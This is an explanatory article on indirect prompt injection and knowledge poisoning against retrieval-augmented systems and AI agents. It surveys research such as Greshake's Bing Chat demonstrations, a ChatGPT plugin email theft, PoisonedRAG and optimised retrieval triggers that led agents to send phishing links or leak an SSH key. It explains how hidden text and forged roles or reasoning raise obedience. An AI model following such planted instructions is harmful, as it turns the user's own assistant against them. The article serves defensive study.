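# Indirect prompt injection through retrieved documents, and the kill-chain view of attacks on AI agents

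## Retrieval pipelines, AI agents and indirect prompt injection

A question-answering system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents relevant to a query and gives them to a language model along with the query. The model can then answer from text outside its training data, such as a firm's own manuals or this morning's news. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in a document that the system fetches on someone else's behalf, and the model follows them as though they came from its operator or user. If the model can also send email or run code, the attack can do much more damage than producing a bad answer. Some security researchers now describe these attacks as a kill chain, a network-defence term for an attack that proceeds in stages, each of which gives the defender a chance to stop it.

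### From document to answer

A hypothetical software company has a help assistant for its support staff. The assistant answers from the product manual, from internal help pages, and from a public forum where customers post problems and fixes. Anyone with an email address can open a forum account. The company includes the forum because customers often find a workaround months before anyone updates the manual.

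Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the work of such a system into an offline phase, which prepares the documents, and an online phase, which runs each time somebody asks a question. In the offline phase, software collects the pages and cuts them into short pieces, or chunks. Chunk size is a compromise because, as Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a long chunk buries its main point and a short one can lose its meaning. A separate model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The chunks and their embeddings go into a searchable store called the index.

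The index can be very large. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that introduced RAG.

At query time, when a support worker asks how to reset a customer's login, the system turns her question into an embedding too and looks for the stored chunks whose embeddings are closest to it. Lewis and colleagues measured closeness with the inner product, which multiplies two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose these have three. The question is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a forum post about login resets is (0.9, 0.2, 0.0) and a page on holiday pay is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The forum post scores 0.72 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.74 and the holiday page scores 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the post ranks higher.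 The score doesn't depend on who wrote the post or whether it is true.

The system keeps the K best-scoring chunks, a step called top-K retrieval. Lewis and colleagues used five or ten in training. Many later systems add a reranker, another model that compares the question with each candidate chunk more carefully and reorders the candidates before the final selection.

The system then assembles its standing instructions ("you are a help assistant for support staff..."), the retrieved chunks and the worker's question into one text. This text fills the model's context window, which is everything the model reads at once. In their own system, Lewis and colleagues "simply concatenate" the question and the retrieved passage. The window is limited in size, so the system also has to decide what to put first and what to cut. Palanisamy and colleagues regard this packing as a neglected weak point,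 because one chunk can push another out of the window.

The model then writes its answer or makes a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to perform an action, such as opening a customer's ticket or sending an email.

One attraction of the 2020 design was that its builders could update the system's information by replacing the index, without retraining the model. This also helps attackers, because anyone who can write to the index can change the system's answers without touching the model. At the software company, that includes every forum member.

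### Attacker, user and victim

The term "prompt injection" predates attacks through retrieved documents. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He asked it to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

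A day later the programmer Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL injection works when a careless web developer builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor types a piece of command language, the database runs it. Developers were building prompts for GPT-3 in the same way, by adding a stranger's words to their own instructions. Databases have a good remedy, the parameterised query, which passes the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

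In these early cases, the application's own user typed the hostile text. This is called direct prompt injection, and its victim is usually whoever runs the application. On 15 September 2022, for example, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Twitter users soon got the bot to repeat its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The pranks embarrassed the startup, but the users gained little else.

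In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places hostile instructions in content that the system reads for someone else, who becomes the victim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injection by this relationship between attacker and victim. It also notes that the two differ in scale, because one poisoned page can compromise every user whose application retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker.

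In a direct attack at the software company, a member of staff would type a request designed to extract something the assistant should withhold. In an indirect attack, a stranger would write a forum post that looks like a fix for login trouble but includes a passage asking any AI system that reads it to email the customer's record to an outside address. Weeks later, the support worker asks her ordinary question, and the post is among the top K results. She has done nothing careless and may never see the post.

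Greshake and co-authors described the indirect form in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). The original abstract, which Schneier reproduced on his security blog in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), mentioned demonstrations only "within synthetic applications", meaning mock programs the researchers had built themselves. By 1 March, Willison had linked to an attack on a real product, Microsoft's search chatbot, in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (2023). Bing Chat could read the pages open in the user's browser, if the user allowed it. Greshake hid ordinary text at font size zero on his demonstration page, which was enough to make the chatbot coax personal information out of the user and pass it to an attacker. The user did not have to ask about the page, only to chat while it was open.

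A later version of the paper has the fuller set of tests. The researchers built the mock programs by connecting OpenAI models, including GPT-4, to tools for searching, fetching web addresses, reading and sending email, and storing notes, all of which returned prepared content. To test Bing Chat, they put the instructions in hidden comments on local web pages and opened those pages beside the chatbot. In one session, the hidden text told the chatbot only to persuade the user without arousing suspicion, and specified none of the steps that followed. The researcher, posing as a user, asked about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot answered, asked about his plans, learned that he was a journalist, got his name and then offered him a link to a secret community, with a code made from his name.

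Greshake and co-authors report that in most cases the chatbot kept following the planted instructions for the rest of the conversation. Their attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were much more fragile and lost most of their effect inside larger programs.

The researchers reported no success rates because they thought these too hard to measure in open conversation. They left that for later work, noting only that their prompts often worked at the first attempt. To avoid harming other people, they also planted nothing on the public web. In the Bing Chat tests, the hostile page was already open on the user's screen, so it did not have to be retrieved by a search. The tests are good evidence of what can happen once hostile text is in the context window, but they don't show how hard it is to get it there when a RAG system must retrieve it from an index of millions of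 chunks.

### Knowledge poisoning and jailbreaking

An attacker who can write to the index can also plant false statements so that the system gives wrong answers, which is called knowledge poisoning. A forum post that gives the wrong refund period is poisoning, whereas one that tells the assistant to issue a refund is injection. Mu and colleagues, who reviewed 152 papers on the security of RAG, list the two as separate threats, though both enter while the operator is building the index. Both kinds of text must resemble the target question closely enough to be among the top K results. A poisoned text must then be convincing enough to override what the model learned in training, while an injected text must get the model to follow its instructions.

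Poisoning and indirect prompt injection can produce the same wrong answer, so the answer's content does not always show which attack caused it. Greshake and co-authors used an injected instruction to make Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, whereas a poisoner would have planted a false biography. Poisoning accounts for 28.4% of the literature that Mu and colleagues surveyed, the largest share of any topic. Its results on getting a planted text retrieved carry over to injection fairly directly, but its results on getting a model to repeat a falsehood do not show how readily the model would send an email.

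Prompt injection is more commonly confused with jailbreaking. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse or its operator told it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that exploits the way it combines a developer's trusted prompt with someone else's untrusted text, so an attack that doesn't involve this combination isn't prompt injection. Jailbreaking, by his definition, attacks the safety filters of the model itself. Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* keeps both definitions.

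Jailbreaking and prompt injection can each happen without the other. A user who talks a bare chatbot into explaining how to make a bomb has jailbroken it without injecting anything. A forum post that makes a help assistant send an email may need no jailbreak, because sending email is part of the assistant's job. Brodt and colleagues likewise argue that if the planted instructions ask for something the model would do anyway, getting them into the context window may be enough. Training models to refuse harmful requests is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, since a request to forward a file is harmless in most settings.

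An indirect prompt injection can also carry a jailbreak. At the time of Greshake's tests, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a known jailbreak, but it accepted jailbreaks that arrived through a web page.

The term "prompt injection" is still used inconsistently. The security firm Pillar notes in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison's narrower definition is more useful for retrieved documents because it focuses on where the text came from.

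### Retrieval joined to action

A chatbot that only retrieves and answers can mislead its user, but it needs the user's help to do much more. In the Bing Chat session, the journalist still had to give his name and click the link. Tools can let a chatbot act without that help.

In May 2023, indirect prompt injection was shown to work against ChatGPT plugins, which let OpenAI's chatbot call outside services. Greshake and co-authors had no access to plugins, so others demonstrated the attacks. Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* (2023) reported the first attack on a plugin that he had seen in the wild. Someone had added instructions to the end of a video's transcript, more or less as a joke, and ChatGPT followed them when a user asked for a summary. A few days later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a more serious attack, which Willison's *Let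 ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (2023) describes step by step. ChatGPT used one plugin to fetch a web page containing hostile instructions, which led it to read the latest messages in the user's Gmail account with a second plugin. It then summarised an email, appended the encoded summary to a web address, and loaded that address through the first plugin, which sent the summary to whoever controlled the site.

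Each plugin worked as designed, but the web page had supplied the sequence of calls that carried out the theft. A Tom's Hardware reporter reproduced the effect harmlessly in *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*. He added a line about flights to a copy of an article and asked ChatGPT for a summary, and ChatGPT began planning a trip to Hawaii without asking him. Rehberger wrote in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace the Red, that most earlier demonstrations had been amusing and harmless, but that plugins and browsing had made indirect injection a reality for ChatGPT.

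A language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps, is an agent. In an agent, retrieval becomes one more tool. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, trace the change from the fixed pipeline, which retrieves once and then writes, through systems such as ReAct, which alternated reasoning with actions, and WebGPT, which ran its own web searches before answering. They model the result as a loop. At each step *t* the agent has a working memory *M*ₜ, which begins as the user's question. On the basis of that memory it chooses an action: retrieve, reason, use some other tool, or stop and answer. Whatever text *o*ₜ a retrieval returns joins the memory, so that, in slightly simplified notation,

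*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ {*o*ₜ}

and the agent chooses its next action on the basis of the enlarged memory.

An attacker has two advantages when the target is an agent rather than a fixed retrieval pipeline. First, a fixed pipeline searches once, using the question the user typed, so the planted document has to match that question. An agent writes its own queries, perhaps a dozen for one task, and the document can match any of them. A support worker might ask only why a customer cannot log in, while the agent goes on to search for error codes, browser versions and account settings. Second, once the planted text has been retrieved into the agent's working memory, it can influence every later step, including what the agent searches for next.

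Greshake and co-authors had already tried this second effect on a small scale in one of their mock programs. A user asked a search assistant about Albert Einstein, and the assistant fetched a page with a short instruction, hidden in a comment, to search for a particular keyword. That search returned a second set of instructions, which could be as long and conspicuous as the attacker liked because they were not part of the page the user had asked about and she would never see them.

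## How a planted document gets indexed and retrieved

A planted document has no effect until the indexing software adds it to the index and a search ranks it among the top K results for a question somebody asks. Indexing is often easy to achieve, but retrieval is harder, and many early demonstrations, including Greshake's on Bing Chat, skipped the retrieval step.

### Who can write to the index

The attacker's basic move is to leave a doctored document in a place that the system indexes. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes this in *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. At the software company, the attacker could use the forum. For systems that draw on the web, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) notes that an attacker can edit Wikipedia, post fake news or set up a website. It cites a conservative estimate that attackers could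 maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

An email assistant is even more exposed, because it indexes whatever arrives and anyone who knows the address can send it something. Support tickets and shared files raise the same problem when a company indexes them. A customer can add text to the index by filing a ticket, and a contractor can do so by editing files in a single indexed folder. The company may think of both sources as internal even though outsiders wrote part of them.

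A planted document can also contain a forged second document. MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes an ordinary entry that includes a passage formatted so that the model treats it as a separate search result, with a title, author and date chosen by the attacker. An administrator cannot delete the forged result directly, because the database has no separate entry for it.

### Text that people cannot see

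A forum moderator would probably remove a post that openly told AI systems to email out customer records, but could miss the same instruction if the page's styling hid it. The moderator sees the page as a browser displays it, while indexing software often extracts all the text in the file, including hidden text.

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested five hiding places that commonly survive this extraction, using 6,200 pages written in the style of social media. The prompt told the models not to follow instructions in retrieved text. They still followed the planted instruction for 34.0% of queries when it was in text marked as hidden, 30.1% when it was in text positioned off the edge of the screen, 27.8% when it was in the description attached to an image, 23.2% when it was among zero-width characters, which take up no space on the page, and 9.6% when it was in labels meant for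 screen-reading software. Cutting the pages into longer or shorter chunks changed these rates by at most 2.2 percentage points, while cleaning the pages before indexing lowered most of them.

These percentages understate how much hidden text gets into an index, because an attack succeeded only if the search also returned the page and the model followed the hidden text. They come from tests on open models released in 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mistral 7B.

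An attacker may not need to hide the text. Of the attacks that still worked after Guo and Wei applied all their defences, 49% used visible instructions in the body of the page. An instruction halfway down a long forum thread could go unnoticed for months.

### The contest for the top K

Most current systems measure the closeness of two embeddings by their cosine similarity. For a question with embedding *q* and a text with embedding *d*,

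cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The numerator is the inner product of the two embeddings, and the denominator is the product of their lengths, so a text cannot score well merely because its numbers are large. The result lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier three-number example, the cosine similarity with the question is about 0.99 for the forum post and 0.24 for the holiday page.

A planted text *p* reaches the model if fewer than K other texts in the index *D* score above it:

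|{*d* ∈ *D* : cos(*q*, *d*) > cos(*q*, *p*)}| < K

Suppose the system gives the model the five highest-scoring texts (K = 5), and a support worker asks why a customer cannot log in after a password reset. The scores here are invented. The company's best genuine texts score 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.77, 0.75 and 0.72. A forum post containing only commands to an AI system scores 0.20, lower than hundreds of other texts. The attacker rewrites it as a plausible post about password resets with the commands in the middle, and it scores 0.76. Only four texts score higher, so the post ranks fifth and is given to the model. At 0.74, it would have ranked sixth and been left out.

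An obscure question makes the attack easier. If the worker asks about an error code that the manual barely mentions, the five best genuine texts might score 0.55, 0.51, 0.48, 0.46 and 0.43, and the planted post only has to score above 0.43 to enter the top five.

The attacker usually cannot see the scores of competing documents, because he can add to the index but not read it. The best he can do is push his own document's score as high as possible.

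### Early corpus poisoning and PoisonedRAG

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small number of planted passages could do this against the embedding-based search systems of the time. The passages even reached the top results for questions the attackers had not seen, on subjects such as finance. But the attack needed the embedding model's internal parameters, and *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that it also assumed a complete set of training questions.

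Those passages were meaningless strings of characters, so they could spoil search results but could not convey anything to a language model. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes a later, faster method that produces text that is still nonsense but statistically closer to natural writing, and so harder for a filter to catch.

Zou and colleagues wanted a model to give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, and they worked out that each planted text had to meet two conditions. Under the retrieval condition, the text must rank in the top K results for the question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads the text. Because these conditions can conflict, the researchers built each text from two parts. GPT-4 wrote a short false passage to meet the generation condition. To meet the retrieval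 condition, an attacker who knew nothing about the embedding model put the target question in front of that passage, since the question is the text most similar to itself.

Tests on Natural Questions, a benchmark with about 2.7 million Wikipedia texts, show why a planted text needs both the question and a false passage. The attacker planted five texts per question, and the search returned five. Planted texts containing only the question filled all five places but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. False passages alone filled about half the places and produced the false answer for 69% of questions. Texts with both parts filled 96% of the places and succeeded for 97% of questions. On two other benchmarks, the combined texts succeeded for 99% and 91% of questions with the same model, Google's PaLM 2. The paper summarizes its overall success rate as about 90%. The meaningless passages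 of the earlier kind filled nearly every place but produced the false answer in 3% of cases or fewer.

The test favored the attacker because, with five planted texts and K = 5, nearly all the retrieved text was planted. In a later replication with one planted text per question, the same method succeeded on 58% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset with Llama 2 7B. Zou and colleagues had reached 97% with the same model and five texts.

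The false statements used in knowledge poisoning are also easier to retrieve than planted instructions. A false statement about refunds naturally resembles a question about refunds, but a support worker would ask almost nothing that resembles an order to email a file to a stranger. When Zou and colleagues planted instructions for comparison, they included the target question in each one, and those texts filled 73% of the places in the retrieved results on Natural Questions.

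### Getting an arbitrary instruction retrieved

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper from the USENIX Security conference, studied whether an attacker can get any instruction retrieved, however little it has to do with the question. They divide the planted text into an attack fragment, which carries the instruction, and a trigger fragment placed in front of it, which exists only to raise the score. Taking the attack fragment *A* as given, they look for the trigger *x*, within a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), that maximises

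*f*(*x*) = cos(*E*(*q*), *E*(*x* ‖ *A*))

where *E* is the embedding model and ‖ joins two texts together. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals, only the ability to submit texts and get their embeddings back, which several companies sell as a service. Chang and colleagues prove that finding a trigger guaranteed to clear a given score can be computationally intractable (NP-hard), even for simple kinds of embedding. Their search therefore settles for a good trigger instead of the best one.

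Researchers tested planted texts on 11 retrieval benchmarks covering finance, medicine, argument, fact-checking and other fields. They took 100 questions from each benchmark and planted one text per question, which contained an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything. The search returned five texts per question, and the instruction alone was never among them. With a ten-token trigger, a string added to get the text retrieved, the planted text appeared in the top five for 94.1% of questions on average. The rate was 63.0% with five tokens and 28.4% with three.

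The paper's abstract reports near-100% retrieval, which is accurate for eight of the eleven benchmarks. Retrieval was 88%, 78% and 74% on the other three, and rose with longer triggers. The size of the collection had no visible effect, and one with 5.4 million documents was as vulnerable as much smaller ones. The attack's success depended instead on competition from genuine texts. On MS MARCO, a large web-search benchmark, the fifth-best genuine text scored 0.75 on average where the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 where it failed. A well-written manual that answers common questions directly may therefore give a help assistant some protection on those questions.

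The finding that unoptimised text is never retrieved is narrow, because the attack fragment in that test was not about any topic. Chang and colleagues also reran the PoisonedRAG experiment, where a false but relevant passage with no trigger reached the top five for 56% of questions on Natural Questions, 46% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. An attacker who works an instruction into a believable post about login resets probably starts with a retrieval rate closer to those figures than to zero.

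The researchers compared eight embedding models, using only the finance benchmark. They report near-perfect retrieval with all eight, although elsewhere in the paper they give 80% for OpenAI's model. Larger and newer models were no safer. Building a trigger for one question took up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 with OpenAI or Voyage AI and $0.76 with the most expensive service. With smaller open models, building one took a few minutes on a single graphics processor. The method also worked when the query was an image and the index contained captions. Five tokens were enough to get the planted caption retrieved for all 20 test images.

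### From retrieval to a leaked key

Chang and colleagues then connected the search to language models. In plain question answering, a single planted text made most of the 11 models they tried answer "Yes" to nearly every question. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable.

To test agents, the researchers used one employee's mailbox from the public archive of emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A language model wrote ten questions the employee might ask, such as how the firm confirms a deal with a broker. For each question, the researchers planted one email, then ran the agent five times. The rates below are for the strongest version of the attack, in which the email contained both the trigger and a copy of the question.

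| What the planted email was meant to cause | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed false answer | 16% | 4% |
| An outgoing email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| An outgoing email that repeats the planted instructions | 18% | 64% |
| A phishing link sent to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Running a script that leaks an SSH key, one agent | 2% | 22% |
| The same script, several agents working together | 80% | 36% |

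An SSH key is a secret file that lets its holder log in to a server. In these trials, the key was a dummy, and the script sent it to an address on the same machine. The conference abstract by Chang and colleagues gives the GPT-4o result as "over 80%", but the detailed results show 80%, with a standard deviation of 7 points across repetitions.

GPT-4o leaked the key in only 2% of trials when it worked as a single agent. In the multi-agent version, one agent coordinates, another searches the mailbox, and others write and run code. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code receives only a request from an agent it trusts, not the email or the user's question.

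The optimised trigger accounts for only part of that 80%. An email with the question copied into it and no trigger also reached the top five every time, and the agent leaked the key in 56% of trials. When the researchers skipped retrieval and placed the instruction directly in the context window, the rate was 58%. They believe that a closer match to the question also makes the agent more likely to act on the email. This may be true, but the evidence is weak because there were only ten questions and deviations of up to 18 points.

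GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to current agents. The retrieval results should stay relevant longer because they depend on the embedding model and the competing texts. A more careful chat model doesn't change which texts the search returns.

Chang and colleagues also tested three defences at the retrieval stage. Rewording each question before the search lowered retrieval of the planted texts by less than ten points on most benchmarks, although on one about COVID-19 it fell to around 44%. Triggers built against several wordings at once recovered the loss. The second defence filtered out unnatural text using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The planted texts had an average perplexity of 154, against 47 for clean documents, but a simple change to the planted texts lowered theirs to 14. The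 third defence, masking random words, had almost no effect. Masking only the trigger words helped, but a defender would not know which words those were, since many were ordinary ones such as "business".

### What the attacker has to know beforehand

Each trigger is built for one question, which the attacker has to guess. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the same requirement for PoisonedRAG and several other poisoning attacks. It avoids the requirement by adding text to the user's question before it reaches the system, for instance through a compromised browser plugin. This works very well in their tests, but it assumes the attacker has already broken into something, so it isn't an option for someone who can only post on a forum.

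How closely an attacker must guess the user's question depends on the attack. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation Within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that medical search systems reliably returned poisoned documents across 225 combinations of settings when users asked the questions the attacker had chosen. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a text built to change the answer to one question failed on a related question until the researchers rewrote it as more general false knowledge.

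The best measurements of partial guesses come from Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They planted five texts per question in a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. For long questions, an attacker who knew two of the important words, chosen at random, got at least one planted text into the top ten results 39.5% of the time. Knowing four words raised this to 89.5%. A help assistant is an easy target in this respect because its users keep asking the same things. At the software company, "reset", "login", "customer" and "password" are not hard to guess.

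In the attack described by Chang and colleagues, the attacker also needs to know, or guess, which embedding model the system uses. Triggers built with one model in Alibaba's Qwen family worked well on others in the family, but those built with the smallest Qwen model reached the top five only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Triggers built with OpenAI's model reached the top five on other models 74% of the time on average.

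### Keyword search, reranking and rewritten queries

Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search, and they name hybrid search and reranking as gaps in their evaluation. Hybrid search combines the embedding score with a keyword score, usually BM25, which is higher when a document contains the question's words, especially rare ones.

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, reports that switching from embedding search to hybrid search was enough to stop one family of attacks. He optimised 50 pairs of documents against an embedding model and planted them among 67,941 posts from a security forum. With embedding search, both documents of a pair reached the top five results in 38% of cases. With hybrid search, this never happened. When he optimised the documents for keywords as well, 20% to 44% of the pairs succeeded, although he ran that test on only 2,000 posts.

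Thornton's results on Wikipedia articles are less reassuring, because all 25 pairs were retrieved in every configuration, including hybrid search. He scores these attacks as failures because the documents also came up for innocent questions and so were not stealthy. That criterion is reasonable for an attacker who wants to stay hidden for months, but it may not matter to one who needs only a single email to reach a single agent.

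Sung and colleagues found hybrid search much weaker against texts that simply contain the question. With five such texts per question, at least one reached the top ten for every question on the scientific collection and for 91% on a medical one. Their system paired BM25 with latent semantic analysis, which is older than modern embeddings, but a modern embedding model tested on its own did no better. The two papers are compatible because text optimised only for its embedding may share few words with the question, which lowers its keyword score, whereas a planted post that uses the questioner's words does well on both scores. To get past hybrid search, an attacker therefore has to write about the subject, which they may have been doing anyway.

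Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting any document that repeated too many of the question's words. When they made the rule strict enough to stop most texts built from four words, it threw out the useful documents too, and a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.465 to 0.082.

The evidence on reranking is thinner. Sung and colleagues tested a simple method that reorders results to avoid near-duplicates, and just as many questions had a planted text in the top ten. Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, propose a defensive reranker that slightly disturbs the scoring of each passage and checks for signs of instability. They report better resistance to poisoning across several datasets. Neither study shows how Chang's triggers would fare against an ordinary learned reranker. Such a model might well push down a string of odd tokens followed by commands, but it would be less likely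 to push down a believable post about login resets, because it judges relevance.

Chang and colleagues found that planted emails can still be retrieved when an agent rewrites the user's question as its own search query. In their logs, a full question about how many deal discrepancies occur each day became a search for "deal discrepancies report". Emails with a trigger optimised for the user's words still reached the top five results in at least 98% of trials in every task. The rewriting did weaken a simpler attack in one task, where emails that only copied the user's question reached the top five 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini. In that mailbox, at least, the agent's queries stayed close enough to the user's meaning for the triggers to work. But a planted email has limited competition in a single employee's mailbox, and the same rewriting could make the attack harder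 in an index of millions of chunks.

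## Why a model follows instructions found in a document

After a search returns the planted forum post, the system puts it in the context window with the company's standing instructions and the support worker's question. A new employee who found an order to email out a customer's record halfway down a forum thread would wonder who wrote it. A language model has less evidence of who wrote the order, because the post reaches it in the same form as the company's instructions and the worker's question.

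### One sequence of tokens

A model reads its context window as a single sequence of tokens. The surrounding software adds special markers to show which text is the operator's instructions, the user's message, the model's own output or the result of a tool call. Documents that an agent retrieves through tool calls are marked as tool results, but a simple RAG pipeline may paste retrieved chunks next to the question with no marker of their own.

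Developers train models to give these roles different degrees of authority. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the rules that several developers have published. Under these rules, the operator's instructions rank above the user's, and retrieved documents, web pages and tool results have no authority. The model should use a document as information and never follow instructions in it.

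But the markers are tokens too, and the model learned what they mean from examples. No separate mechanism stops the text after a "tool result" marker from changing what the model does next. The text has to influence the model somewhat, or the model could not use the document to answer the question. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) reports the argument by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that current language models have no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predict the next token.

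An outsider normally cannot insert the real markers, because the software adds them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that an outsider may not need to. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles and recorded the numbers the model computed internally for each token. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from those numbers which role's markers surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

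The researchers next applied the probes to conversations in which the markers did not match the wording. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when the markers were correct. They scored 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words.

A second test was closer to an agent reading a web page. Ye and colleagues took user messages from 200 real conversations and marked them as tool output. Across four open models, the probes still scored the messages 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output. The markers had some effect, since the user score in one model fell from 99.7% to 87.6%. The paper's claim that sounding like a role is "indistinguishable" from having it is therefore slightly too strong, but wording clearly mattered more than markers. The four models had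 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

### What makes obedience more likely

If a model infers who is speaking partly from wording, a planted instruction should work better when it resembles text from someone with authority. Ye and colleagues tested this with an agent asked to summarise a web page. Each page contained the same command to send a private file to an outside server, inside one of 212 wrappers. Some wrappers claimed that the text came from the user, and others imitated the layout of a chat.

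Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's internal "user" score was in the lowest group and 70% of the time when it was in the highest. Wrappers that claimed to quote the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% of scores. The score also predicted success among wrappers that claimed the same source. This is good evidence that the score is a useful warning sign, although a wrapper could raise both the score and the model's compliance for some other reason.

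A related experiment gives better evidence of cause. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer and then act on its conclusions. The researchers planted text that imitated this reasoning and argued for sending the file. An ordinary planted command succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on most of the models tested, and in 26% on the weakest. Adding the imitation reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

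They then used a set of harmful chat requests to test which part of the imitation mattered. When they reworded the false reasoning to remove the model's characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

The position of text in the context window also matters. Earlier research had found that operators' instructions become less effective as they get longer, and Ye and colleagues offer an explanation. The further a token was from the start of the window, the less strongly the model represented it as part of the operator's instructions, and inserting extra markers did not help. A rule against obeying documents may therefore work less well at the end of a long list of instructions. Guo and Wei's tests with hidden text showed that even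 a clearly stated rule is only partly effective.

The evidence that relevance to the task matters is weaker. McHugh lists four purposes for the harmless text around an instruction: to look normal to human readers, get the document retrieved, lead the model to expect ordinary content, and use up reviewers' attention. His framework classifies attacks and includes no measurements of its own. Chang and colleagues' small email experiment suggested that agents act more readily on text that matches the user's question.

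Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets, classified several thousand of them by how the text influences the model, and found that most combined several techniques. Besides imitating a trusted source, an attack can give the model a reason to comply, place it in an invented situation or dictate the form of its reply. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which attackers could adjust their messages, entrants favoured approaches that the standard benchmarks rarely include, so a model can do well on those benchmarks and still be vulnerable to the attacks people prefer.

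### False data instead of commands

Planted text can also mislead an agent without giving it any orders. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. They start from the fact that a tool usually returns a record that mixes more and less trustworthy data. In an email, for example, the agent has good reason to trust the sender's address, which the mail service fills in, but little reason to trust the body, which the sender writes.

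Suppose a support worker tells the help assistant to use only fixes posted by the company's own engineers. The forum software labels each post with its author and role. A stranger writes a post containing text that looks like the end of his post and the start of another by an engineer. The forum's database stores this as one post, but the model reads it as two. It then follows the worker's instruction and recommends the stranger's "fix" because it appears to come from an engineer. MITRE's forged search result, hidden inside an ordinary index entry, works in much the same way.

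Choi and colleagues write the difference as a pair of approximate equations. Let *I* be the instructions, *D*ₜ the trusted data, *D*ᵤ the untrusted data and *D*ₐ the attacker's text, which always enters as part of the untrusted data. In an ordinary injection, the model responds as though the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ ‖ *D*ₐ)) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *D*ₐ, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ))

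In agent data injection, it responds as though the text were part of the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ ‖ *D*ₐ)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ ‖ *D*ₐ, *D*ᵤ))

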